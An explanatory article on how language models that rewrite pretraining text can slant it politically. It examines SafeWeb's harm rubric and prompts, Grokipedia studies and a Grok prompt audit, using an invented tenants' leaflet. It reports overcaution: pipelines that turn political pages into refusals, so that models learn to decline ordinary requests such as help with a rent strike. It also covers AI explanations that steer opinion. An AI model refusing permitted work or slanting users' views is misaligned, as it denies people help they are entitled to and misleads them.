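# Political and stylistic bias from models that rewrite pretraining text

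## Why models rewrite pretraining text, and how slant can enter

A large language model acquires most of its general knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, from a corpus that can run to trillions of words. Developers used to take that text from the web, discard the worst of it and train on the rest. Since 2024, many have also had language models rewrite the pages first. Some tell the rewriting model (the rewriter) to neutralize or criticize text that looks harmful or resembles propaganda, which requires it to distinguish manipulation from ordinary political argument. The rewriter's judgment and style then affect the text that the next model learns from.

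Take an invented leaflet from a tenants' union:

> The parasites who own Elm Court have put our rents up 30 percent in two years while mould climbs our children's bedroom walls. Don't pay the June increase. Come to the town hall on Tuesday and make the council vote for a rent freeze.

A rewriter with orders to remove inflammatory language might return this:

> The owners of Elm Court have put our rents up 30 percent in two years while mould climbs our children's bedroom walls. Don't pay the June increase. Come to the town hall on Tuesday and make the council vote for a rent freeze.

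Or it might return this:

> Tenants of Elm Court report that rents have risen 30 percent in two years and that some bedrooms have mould. The council meets on Tuesday.

The longer rewrite has lost one insult. The shorter one has also lost the rent strike and the rent freeze, though nothing in it is false. For a single leaflet the difference hardly matters. But a developer applies the same instruction to an enormous number of pages. If the rewriter tends to strip the demands from tenants' leaflets and leave them in landlords' press releases, the corpus acquires a slant: a systematic shift in stance, emphasis or treatment that favors one side across many documents. (Stance means the position a text takes on a contested question.)

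### What pretraining does with text

In pretraining, a model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights θ to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by minimizing the average loss L(θ; x) over all documents x in the corpus. The loss has no separate term for tone or politics. The model learns to assign higher probability to phrases that are common in the corpus.

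Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rephrasing the Web* that a model trained on web pages plus rewrites minimizes its loss over the two together, so it is no longer trained to match the web exactly. Their models were slightly worse at predicting the original web text but better at predicting most other kinds. Post-training, which later turns the pretrained model into an assistant, may hide or undo some of pretraining's effects.

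### Why developers rewrite pages they could delete

Good text is scarce. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Recycling the Web* that quality filters often remove up to 99 percent of an initial web scrape, and they cite a forecast that developers will exhaust the public stock of text between 2026 and 2032. Training repeatedly on the good pages brings diminishing returns after about four passes. Rewriting by a model can make some of the discarded pages usable. In the paper's experiments, about 82 percent of the rewritten documents added came from pages the filter would have discarded.

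Another reason to rewrite pretraining text is to change its format. People mostly use language models by chatting with them, but *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI team, 2025) reports that GPT-4o labeled less than 2.7 percent of 10,000 random web samples as conversational. A rewriter can turn a news article into questions and answers.

Neither motive has anything to do with politics, but pipelines built for these purposes process political pages along with everything else.

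Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that deleting harmful pages outright risks losing valuable information, including the history of atrocities. They prefer recontextualization, which means rewriting a harmful document so that it explains or warns about its content instead of simply repeating it. They used this method to produce SafeWeb, a 100-billion-token dataset. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the aim of recontextualization as keeping the useful factual knowledge while framing the material as risky or inappropriate to act on.

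Some developers still delete unwanted content instead of rewriting it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes automated filters that remove or redact it. Deletion can also slant a corpus if the filter catches more of one side's pages. Unlike deletion, though, rewriting adds new sentences, and a model trained on them cannot distinguish them from the original author's.

### The pipeline, step by step

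Published pipelines differ in detail but share most of this sequence.

1. **Score.** Classifiers rate every page for quality, for harm or for both. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, ran three quality classifiers, took the highest of the three ratings for each page and sorted the pages into five grades.
2. **Choose a prompt.** Su and colleagues paired low-grade pages with a request for a Wikipedia-style paraphrase. High-grade pages also went through prompts for question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages and lists of facts.
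3. **Generate.** The rewriter receives the prompt and the page, usually in pieces, because long inputs tend to come back over-simplified. Maini, Seto and colleagues capped each piece at 300 tokens after noticing that longer rewrites often lost information.
4. **Filter.** Scripts strip out stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:" and discard fragments. Some pipelines then score the rewrites and keep only the best.
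5. **Mix.** Developers usually combine the rewrites with original pages, often half and half. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that a mixture with one third rephrased text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text at larger data budgets. Rephrased text alone was no faster. Not everyone mixes: *It's All Training* (2026) presents a pretraining corpus that is entirely synthetic, with no raw web pages to dilute the generator's habits.
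6. **Train** the new model on the result.

Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, write the core of this compactly. If x is an original page, p the prompt and R the rewriter, then the rewrite is x′ = R(p, x). With a quality score Q and cut-offs τ, the final corpus is

{x : Q(x) ≥ τ₁} ∪ {x′ : Q(x′) ≥ τ₂},

that is, the originals that pass one threshold together with the rewrites that pass another.

WRAP, a method from Maini, Seto and colleagues, used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages from C4, a public collection of web text, in four styles that ranged from toddler-level to abstruse. It sped up pretraining about threefold for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Nemotron-CC, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, applied the idea to a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic.

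Nguyen and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington built REWIRE, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model to reason about a page's purpose and then write an improved version. They generated about 400 billion tokens and trained on the highest-scoring tenth. BeyondWeb, from the data company DatologyAI, rewrites pages into many formats and was used in producing a 7-trillion-token training set.

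The scale of rewriting has kept growing. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these are web text that DatologyAI rephrased with methods that build on BeyondWeb. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data a standard component of training. They have also publicly released 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text.

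### Where slant can enter

Slant can enter when a classifier flags a page, when a developer writes the prompt, when the rewriter adds or drops something, and when a filter removes some of the rewrites.

Slant can enter when classifiers choose which pages to rewrite. Maini, Goyal and colleagues scored pages for harm with two classifiers and kept the higher score, to miss as few unsafe pages as possible. This probably also flags more harmless pages. If the classifiers flag pages by angry tenants more often than pages by polite landlords, more of the tenants' pages will be rewritten, and the corpus will be lopsided even if the rewriter is even-handed.

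Slant can enter through the prompt. One prompt from Su and colleagues includes the line "Disregard content that does not contain useful facts or knowledge." A rewriter that followed this line literally would keep the fact of the 30 percent rent increase but drop the appeal "Don't pay the June increase." The result would be close to the shorter Elm Court version, even though the prompt contains no instruction to neutralize anything.

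Models often shorten the text they rewrite. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrased documents averaged 708 tokens against 1,243 for the originals, though a cap of 1,024 tokens on each rewrite explains part of the gap. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German language model, reports turning 84 billion tokens of lower-quality web pages into 73 billion and suggests that the rewriter probably left out repetitive, colloquial and non-educational material. Text from leaflets, which is often colloquial and seldom educational, could be lost this way.

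Rewriters also add material. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may introduce new knowledge and change a text's meaning considerably. Even a very small addition can shift the slant. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives an example. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban in 2019. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, opens its version with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". A classifier that estimates whether an author supports conservatives gave a probability near zero for the Wikipedia sentence and near one for Grokipedia's. The slant can differ like this even if both sentences are accurate. A rewriter could add a similar phrase to any page about a politician, although Grokipedia is not a pretraining pipeline and one pair of sentences doesn't establish a pattern.

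Telling a model to preserve meaning does not reliably stop it from shifting a text's stance. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models edited human-written posts to improve them. One of the models, Google's gemma-3-12b-it, moved the average stance on every topic tested.

The choice of rewriter may affect political slant more than benchmark scores. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarized balanced sets of left, center and right-leaning news articles. Between 44 and 54 percent of the output of the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while 63 and 66 percent of the output of two Gemma-3 models leaned right. The DatologyAI team tried rewriters from four model families and found that the models trained on their text scored within about a point of each other on benchmarks. The two studies used mostly different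 models, and summarizing several articles is a different task from rewriting one page. Still, a developer who compared rewriters only by benchmark could miss differences in their political slant.

Nguyen and colleagues trained their filter to select text resembling synthetic instruction data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple terms. A rewrite that still reads like a leaflet resembles neither, so if the rewriter produced both versions of the Elm Court text, such a filter would probably favor the one without the demand. This is an inference from how they built the filter; their tests measured benchmark performance.

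### Slant, homogenization and error

Slant is easy to confuse with homogenization (a loss of variety between texts in wording, structure, tone or voice) and with factual error, but each can occur without the others. The shorter Elm Court rewrite is accurate, but it contributes to a slant if only tenants get that treatment. A rewriter that printed 13 percent where the leaflet had 30 would introduce an error, but not a slant if its errors affected landlords and tenants equally. A rewriter that turned every leaflet from either side into the same calm encyclopedic paragraphs, but kept the demands intact, would homogenize the corpus without slanting it.

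Changes in style and stance can occur together. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people who let a model write for them lose their own voice and end up arguing for a different position. Even when asked only to edit a finished essay in line with expert feedback, the model still changed the writing throughout.

The usual check on a rewriter is fidelity, or how fully a rewrite keeps the meaning of its original. Yu and Xiong took 30,000 texts and counted how many of the original's key points each rewrite supported, omitted or contradicted. Their rewriter, which they trained with rewards for faithfulness, kept 95 percent of the points and omitted up to 92 percent fewer than rewriters that work from a prompt alone. High fidelity leaves less room for slant but does not exclude it, because a lost demand counts the same as any other lost point, and the missing 5 percent could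 fall mostly on one side. Yu and Xiong also warn that recycled text may carry biases from the model that generated it. Less is known about Nemotron-CC, because Su and colleagues did not verify that their rewrites were factually accurate or faithful to the originals.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Few studies follow a document from the rewriter to the behavior of a finished model. Niklaus and colleagues come close. They rewrote web text with many combinations of prompt and rewriter and trained a model, called the student, on each result. But they evaluated the students on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics, which would probably not reveal a political slant. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* traces the effect of recontextualized text through to instruction-tuned models, but it measures how often attacks on them succeed,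 not whether they have a political slant.

Other relevant work is on related tasks. For example, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a five-point scale from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing to grade an assistant's replies, not documents for a training corpus. The evidence for or against a political effect therefore comes from studies that mostly cover only one step in how rewriting could produce it.

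| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published instructions | What developers told the rewriter to do | Whether the rewriter did it |
| Annotation studies | Whether people or models agree on what counts as manipulation | What a rewriter does with the passages they mark |
| Rewriting experiments | Whether stance differs between original and rewrite | Whether a student model picks up the difference |
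| Measurements of style | Whether texts become more alike | Whether the likeness favors a side |
| Training experiments | Whether a property of the training text reaches the student model | Whether real rewriters produce that property, and how strongly |
| Mathematical models | What repeated or shared rewriting would do under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold |
| Tests of safeguards | Whether a remedy reduces slant in the setting tested | Whether it works on a whole pretraining corpus |

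## What published rewriting instructions ask the model to do

Maini, Goyal and colleagues published the prompts used to make SafeWeb, a dataset of recontextualized web pages, in an appendix to *Safety Pretraining*. One prompt is for scoring how harmful a page is, and seven more are for rewriting the pages it flags. Two of the seven include an instruction to remove or reframe propaganda. None of the prompts defines "propaganda", so the rewriting model has to decide what counts.

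### What counts as unsafe

The scale runs from 0, for text suitable for everyone, including children, to 5, for text unfit for any public platform. The scorer assigns the highest score for which a page meets a criterion, so one sentence can determine the score of a long page. The criteria below are the most likely to apply to political writing.

| Score | Criteria that political text could meet | What happens to the page |
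|---|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful language, no violence, no reference to illegal activity | Enters the corpus unchanged |
| 1 | Mild profanity, casual mentions of stressful topics | A model rewrites it |
| 2 | Brief, indirect mentions of political or religious beliefs or of controversial topics; minor personal insults; mild legal or financial advice without a disclaimer | A model rewrites it |
| 3 | Insults to social groups, stereotypes, brief mentions of weapons or crimes | A model rewrites it |
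| 4 | Extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, slurs, aggressive derogatory terms | A model turns it into a refusal and a moral lesson |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, calls to action against individuals or groups | A model turns it into a refusal and a moral lesson |

The right-hand column comes from the paper's experiments. Maini and colleagues rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 but thought rewriting could not cover the worst material. They turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons.

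If the criterion for 2 points is applied literally, a single mention of a political belief is enough to send a page to the rewriter. Most pages in the corpus score 0, so either the scorers apply the criterion less strictly or the pages contain little politics. The rubric assigns 2 points to brief, indirect mentions of politics and 4 to extremist beliefs, but it has no criterion for an ordinary editorial that argues openly for lower or higher taxes.

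The prompt's one worked example is the political statement "I think we should overthrow the government because they are all corrupt". It gets 4 points for extremist beliefs and for advocating an illegal act. The imagined writer doesn't propose violence or name a country. An exile could post the same sentence about a dictatorship, and nothing in the rubric would lower the score.

### False alarms

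The final score is the higher of two classifiers' ratings. One is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model prompted with the rubric. The other is gte-base, a much smaller model trained on pages that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had scored.

Taking the higher score catches more harmful pages, since a page slips through only if both classifiers miss it. But for a harmless page, one mistake is enough. Suppose the classifiers wrongly flag shares a and b of the harmless pages, and that their errors are unrelated. Together they wrongly flag

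1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

of them, which is 19 percent if each alone flags 10 percent. The figure is smaller if they tend to err on the same pages, but it can never be lower than the error rate of the worse classifier.

The paper's figures fit this. Of the pages to which GPT-4o-mini gave at least 1 point, gte-base caught 77 percent and Qwen caught 89 percent, while taking the higher of their two scores caught 95 percent. The pair did worse than gte-base alone at matching the exact score, with an F1 of 0.36 against 0.41. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the pair gives points to pages that deserve a 0.

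All these figures were calculated using GPT-4o-mini's scores as the ground truth. If GPT-4o-mini rates one side's politics as riskier than the other's, the comparison would not reveal it, and gte-base would probably have learned the same bias.

The appendix also describes errors by models that the authors tried as scorers. LLaMA 3.1-3B gave 3 points to an article about climate projections of wetter winters and drier summers in Canada's Comox Valley, with the stated reason "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity". Qwen 2.5-1.5B gave 3 points to a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity". LLaMA 3.1-8B gave 4 points to an article about motorized sunglasses that opened with a joke about the end of the world.

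None of these three models is in the final pair, so the examples are not evidence that SafeWeb contains a rewritten climate article. But LLaMA 3.1-8B also does the pipeline's rewriting. In the paper's tests, the LLaMA models often gave 4 or 5 points to pages that human reviewers scored 0. A model that rates pages as dangerous so readily may also soften a lot of what it rewrites, though the paper doesn't test this.

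### Lessons for middle-schoolers

The appendix prints rewriting prompts for seven formats: a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a chat between parent and child, a chat between two friends and a YouTube Kids video. The paper's introduction mentions 12 prompts. The pipeline picks a prompt at random for each page. In all seven printed prompts, the imagined audience is in middle school.

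Six of the prompts include an instruction to keep the original's core or essential ideas. The podcast prompt also includes the instruction to "remove or rephrase any harmful, traumatic, or propaganda-like content". These two instructions conflict for much political writing, because a leaflet's core idea is often what makes it look like propaganda, and the prompt has no rule for choosing between them.

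Every format also requires each sentence to be safe when read alone. This makes sense for a page about explosives, but political arguments often depend on several sentences being read together. A writer may state an opponent's view before rebutting it, or say something outrageous and then qualify it. Under this rule the rewriter has to put the qualification in the same sentence, which could fill a forceful passage with caveats.

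The textbook prompt restricts advocacy the most. It requires the rewriter to present troubling ideas with warnings and explanations, "not as directives or normalized beliefs". A call to vote, strike or boycott is a directive, so if the rewriter classifies one as troubling, it can at most report that some people made the call.

Five of the formats also prescribe an ending. For example, the podcast closes on a positive and constructive message, the parent reassures the child, and one of the friends suggests talking to a trusted adult. Rewriting a pamphlet that ended in anger into one of these formats would therefore add a conciliatory ending.

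Maini and colleagues worried about losing content. Their first prompt asked for a summary with context, and the results were too sanitized and skipped critical details. A second version, with a disclaimer at the top, was wordy and still dropped key points. They then showed failed rewrites to GPT-4o and asked it how to change the prompt to keep more of the content. Asking for a teacher's script worked best. However, they judged the results by reading examples and did not report how many points the rewrites kept.

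Their showcase example rewrites a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The original page notes that two of the Black victims are still hanging in the picture and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about a postcard of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history, often connected to racism. The printed part of the conversation leaves out the place, the date and the souvenir trade, and adds the trees, which the original doesn't mention. Hardly anybody would dispute the parent's moral judgment, but rewriting a page about a rent strike or a border wall this way would require a judgment that many people dispute.

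### The tenants' leaflet in the pipeline

The invented Elm Court leaflet shows how much depends on the score. (SafeWeb began from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, where a real leaflet would be rare. A developer could run the same prompts on any crawl.)

The leaflet calls the owners "parasites", which could be an insult to a social group (3 points) or an aggressive derogatory term (4 points). "Don't pay the June increase" might pass as mild legal advice (2 points), but it is also a call to action against a group of people (5 points). A reasonable scorer could choose 3, 4 or 5.

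With a score of 3, the leaflet goes to the rewriter. Under the textbook prompt the result might look like this, which is again invented:

> **When tenants and owners disagree**
>
> Some families at Elm Court were upset. Their rent had gone up 30 percent in two years, and there was mould in their children's bedrooms. A few tenants wanted to stop paying the latest increase. This is a sensitive idea, because people who do not pay their rent can lose their homes. Others hoped the council would freeze rents. When neighbors listen to each other calmly, they can often find a solution that is fair to everyone.

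The rewrite keeps all the facts and both demands, so a fidelity check that counted key points would probably pass it. But the rewriter added a warning about the strike and not about the mould. It also made up "a few", and the text no longer contains any request to the reader except to stay calm.

If the leaflet scored 4 or 5, the rewriting model would turn it into a refusal. A user might ask for help with a leaflet urging tenants to withhold rent, and the assistant would politely decline, explain the risk of harm and suggest a letter to the owners instead. A model trained on this would learn that assistants don't help organize rent strikes.

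Suppose the owners of Elm Court publish a statement in which they regret the increase, blame rising costs and urge the council to reject a rent freeze. Because the statement contains no insult and no call to withhold anything, it could well score 0 and enter the corpus word for word, including the demand. An abusive leaflet from landlords would get the same treatment as the tenants' leaflet, so the rubric favors people who are in a position to be polite, whether or not they are owners.

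### Results of the safety training

The case for this pipeline is that it made models safer. Maini and colleagues report that their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. They tested small models of 1.7 billion parameters, after further training on harmless math problems, because such training tends to wear away safety habits that a model picked up late. They added the parts of the method one at a time:

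| Training text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages plus rewrites of pages with scores of 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above plus tags that mark harmful passages | about 8% |

Deleting every suspect page made the model less safe than training on the raw web, perhaps because it had never seen harmful text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. Adding the rewrites cut the rate by 10 points compared with deletion, or by 5 compared with raw pages. Most of the reported improvement came with the refusals, lessons and tags, but everything was added in a single order, so it isn't clear how well these would work without the rewrites.

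The measured downsides were small. The average score on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8 percent for raw pages and 43.5 percent with the rewrites included. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 34.6 to 33.0 percent when the rewrites were added to the safe pages. A drop would be expected if rewriting loses details, but this one is small enough to be noise. The paper is inconsistent about refusals of harmless requests. Its introduction reports modest effects on helpfulness, while its section on a test with 300 such requests reports no apparent harm. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, which reuses the same rewrites and refusals, raises the possibility that safety signals reduce capability and helpfulness if they come too early or too strongly.

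None of these evaluations measures political slant. The closest is a count of harmful phrases before and after rewriting, which includes a category for elections. That category lists both "voter suppression" and "voter fraud", accusations that in American politics come mostly from different parties. Rewriting made the listed phrases much rarer overall, but the reported counts are totals for each category, so they don't show whether one party's accusation declined more than the other's.

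The prompts alone cannot prove that LLaMA 3.1-8B treated left and right equally. That would require comparing the rewrites with their originals, which outsiders could do because Maini and colleagues have released the data.

### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

Researchers have compared originals and rewrites for Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose instructions are known mainly from Elon Musk's statements. In June 2025 Musk posted that his company xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". Axios quotes the post as continuing, "Then retrain on that."

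Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train on, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true. According to PolitiFact, the replies included claims that secondhand smoke exposure isn't real and that Covid vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear whether xAI used any of the replies. An xAI employee had already told Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*. xAI called the change unauthorized and reversed it.

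By September the plan was more specific. Grok would look at a source such as a Wikipedia page and determine what was true, partly true, false or missing. It would then "remove the falsehoods, correct the half truths and add the missing context", as Musk told a conference audience (Fortune, 2025). Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* reports that Musk extended the plan to books, PDFs and websites, as a way to clean up Grok's training data.

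Grokipedia went online on October 27, 2025. According to Tuquero (2025), Musk said xAI had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Tuquero found that many entries were almost entirely copied from Wikipedia. Musk had promised that the site would "purge out the propaganda", according to Prospect. The SafeWeb prompts also use the word "propaganda", but the two developers seem unlikely to agree on examples of it.

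It is not clear whether xAI carried out the other half of the plan and trained a Grok model on the rewritten text. Grokipedia could enter training corpora without xAI's help, since it is public and other AI systems already cite it. Updates to it have been irregular. Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) was out of date within two months, when CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok had begun rechecking articles and processing suggested edits.

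### How Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia

The first comparisons of Grokipedia with Wikipedia found a lot of copying, with looser sourcing rules. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) report that Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite more sources of every quality, including conversations with the Grok chatbot. They compared passages by similarity of meaning, and warn that this method can miss a single word that changes how an event comes across.

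Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, looked for changes of that kind by mapping who does what to whom in articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The maps were largely the same in both encyclopedias. The main differences were in evaluative language, where Grokipedia moralized more and focused more on conflict. A rewriter can apparently change an article's tone without changing its account of who did what.

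Two later studies measured political direction. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate the Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about 1,394 members of government from around the world, on a scale from strongly biased against the person to strongly biased in favor. Across the four models, 39 percent of the ratings for Grokipedia were not neutral, compared with 30 percent for Wikipedia. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral on average, although the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings.

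Experts had scored each politician's party on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and gay rights. Grokipedia treated politicians from economically right-wing parties more favorably and those from socially liberal parties less favorably. Wikipedia treated politicians from parties that support gay rights and immigration slightly more favorably. The parties' positions explained 22 percent of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6 percent for Wikipedia.

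The ratings may be unreliable because the judges are language models, and Vlahos and colleagues did not check them against people. All four judges gave the same rating only 24 percent of the time. The judges also used a definition of neutrality modeled on Wikipedia's policy, which might have favored Wikipedia, but 86 percent of the ratings in a sample stayed the same without it.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* uses a different method and reaches a different conclusion. Koch and Posztos ran the classifier from the DeWine example on whole biographies, sentence by sentence. It rated Grokipedia's version as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of Republicans and 53 percent of Democrats. Looking at parties alone, this would seem to be a rightward slant.

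But among 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, those with more conservative voting records had more conservative-sounding biographies in both encyclopedias, and the relationship was about twice as steep in Grokipedia. Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians' biographies to the right and the most liberal ones' to the left, on top of a smaller general shift to the right. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician the way that politician's supporters would. They found no sign of extra favor for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money.

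The two findings are hard to compare because one study rated how favorably an article treats its subject, the other estimated the politics of the article's author, and their samples are very different. Koch and Posztos also concede that their classifier cannot distinguish text that takes a political side from text that describes one. A longer account of a senator's conservative record might sound more conservative without being biased. Still, both studies found that a politician's ideology affects the text more in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

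Musk's description of the instructions gives no reason to expect this pattern. Removing falsehoods and adding context sounds neutral, and few editors would object to it. The studies cannot show whether the instructions caused the pattern, because Grok's training, the sources it consulted or an unpublished line in the prompt could each have produced it.

### Removing one guideline at a time

A researcher can find out what an instruction does by running the same model with and without it. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, which also includes an experiment on edited posts. They studied "Explain this post", a feature on X that has Grok add context to users' posts. X publishes the prompt, which contains four guidelines for a good answer.

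The study used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. Grok generated five explanations of each post, with three bullet points per explanation, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another model, GPT-5.4, labeled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

When a post was pro-choice, 35 percent of Grok's claims supported it and 10 percent opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4 percent opposed it. The paper defines support bias as

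P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post),

which would be zero if Grok backed up both sides equally often. The estimate was 0.24, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.09 to 0.38. A matching measure of how often Grok contradicted each side came to 0.04, also in the pro-life direction.

The researchers then left out one guideline at a time and ran everything again. The first guideline, to provide only relevant context, made the claims more neutral, while the fourth, to provide scientific evidence, made them less neutral. Only the third increased both biases by a statistically significant amount. That guideline is "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions.) Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it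 neither bias was statistically significant.

The audit covers one topic, with posts from 2016, and the labels come from a model. Explaining a post is also a different task from rewriting it. But because the model and the posts stayed the same, Tsirtsis and colleagues could attribute the difference to the guideline, which was not possible in the Grokipedia studies.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and it ends by asking for objectivity. A reader might have suspected a tilt to the right from "based" and "mainstream narratives", but could hardly have guessed its size, or that the request for scientific studies in the next line would not have the same effect. The phrase about propaganda in the SafeWeb prompts could be tested the same way, by having LLaMA 3.1-8B rewrite a set of left-wing and right-wing pages with and without the phrase and comparing what happens to each side's demands.

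## How people and models tell manipulation from advocacy

A rewriting model that isn't given a definition of propaganda has no settled standard to apply. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and professional annotators often mark different phrases in the same article.

Two texts from Elm Court show the difficulty. One is the tenants' leaflet with "parasites" changed to "owners", which leaves an angry but truthful appeal. The other is a notice from the owners, also invented:

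> Over the past nine years, rents at Elm Court have risen by an average of 3 percent a year. Last year we closed 94 percent of repair requests within two weeks.

Suppose that rents stayed flat for seven years and then rose 30 percent in two, and that the owners closed the mould complaints without sending anyone to look. Both sentences in the notice are true, and the average is correct to the nearest percent, but a reader would still get a false impression.

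### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, hardly anything qualifies, and neither Elm Court text does. A looser definition is hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This includes the notice, which works only on readers who don't ask why it covers nine years. The leaflet doesn't qualify, since nobody could miss that it is meant to make them angry. But the definition also excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people notice and still call manipulative.

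Another version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. This reverses the verdicts, because the leaflet arouses anger while the notice offers figures to reason about. The encyclopedia's counterexample is graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which also work through feeling but don't obviously manipulate anyone. A defender could reply that some emotional appeals are rational, but deciding which ones is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

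Trickery accounts address that question directly. In the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 version, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the decision. The leaflet passes this test if mould in a child's bedroom warrants anger. The notice fails because it draws attention to an average that hides the recent increase.

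This is probably the verdict most people would want, but the trickery account has problems too. Charm, nagging and peer pressure can be manipulative, yet they don't seem to trick anyone. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery account the most influential one but argues that it fails. Its supporters also disagree about whose norms count. If the manipulator's own norms count, then owners who sincerely think a nine-year average is the fairest measure haven't manipulated anybody, while a cynical landlord who posted the same words would have. A rewriting model couldn't distinguish the two cases because it has only the words.

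Pressure accounts place manipulation between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies the most. In a standard example, a patient isn't convinced that a drug is necessary but takes it because refusing would upset the doctor. The notice applies no such pressure. The leaflet might if tenants who kept paying could expect their neighbors to shun them, which depends on the building, not the text. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. Some define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

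Real campaigns are harder to judge than Elm Court. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) discusses the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in the advertisement's appeal to fear, though writers often treat it as a textbook case of manipulation. Whether the fear suited the situation depends on how dangerous Goldwater was, and his supporters and opponents would have disagreed about that. Applying the trickery test to a political text can therefore require taking a political position.

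### Lists of persuasion techniques

Researchers who build propaganda datasets avoid much of the difficulty of telling manipulation from advocacy by asking annotators to look for persuasion techniques, which are named rhetorical devices such as flag-waving. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists 18 techniques and annotates 451 articles with them, now known as the PTC corpus. The list includes only techniques that an annotator could judge from the article alone. This excludes card stacking, the selective use of facts to favor one side, because an annotator would have to know which facts the author left out.

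An annotator using this list could find several techniques in the leaflet. "Mould climbs our children's bedroom walls" might be loaded language or an appeal to fear. "Don't pay the June increase" comes close to what the list calls dictatorship, telling the audience exactly what to do and leaving no alternative. The annotator would probably find nothing in the notice, because its technique is card stacking. A rewriter that relied on the same cues would tone down the leaflet and leave the notice unchanged.

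The counts in the PTC corpus show a similar pattern. Loaded language and name calling make up just over half of the 7,485 marked passages. The annotators marked only 48 red herrings, 17 cases of deliberate vagueness and 15 straw men (distorted versions of an opponent's view). Propagandists may use insults more often than straw men, but insults are also easier to spot.

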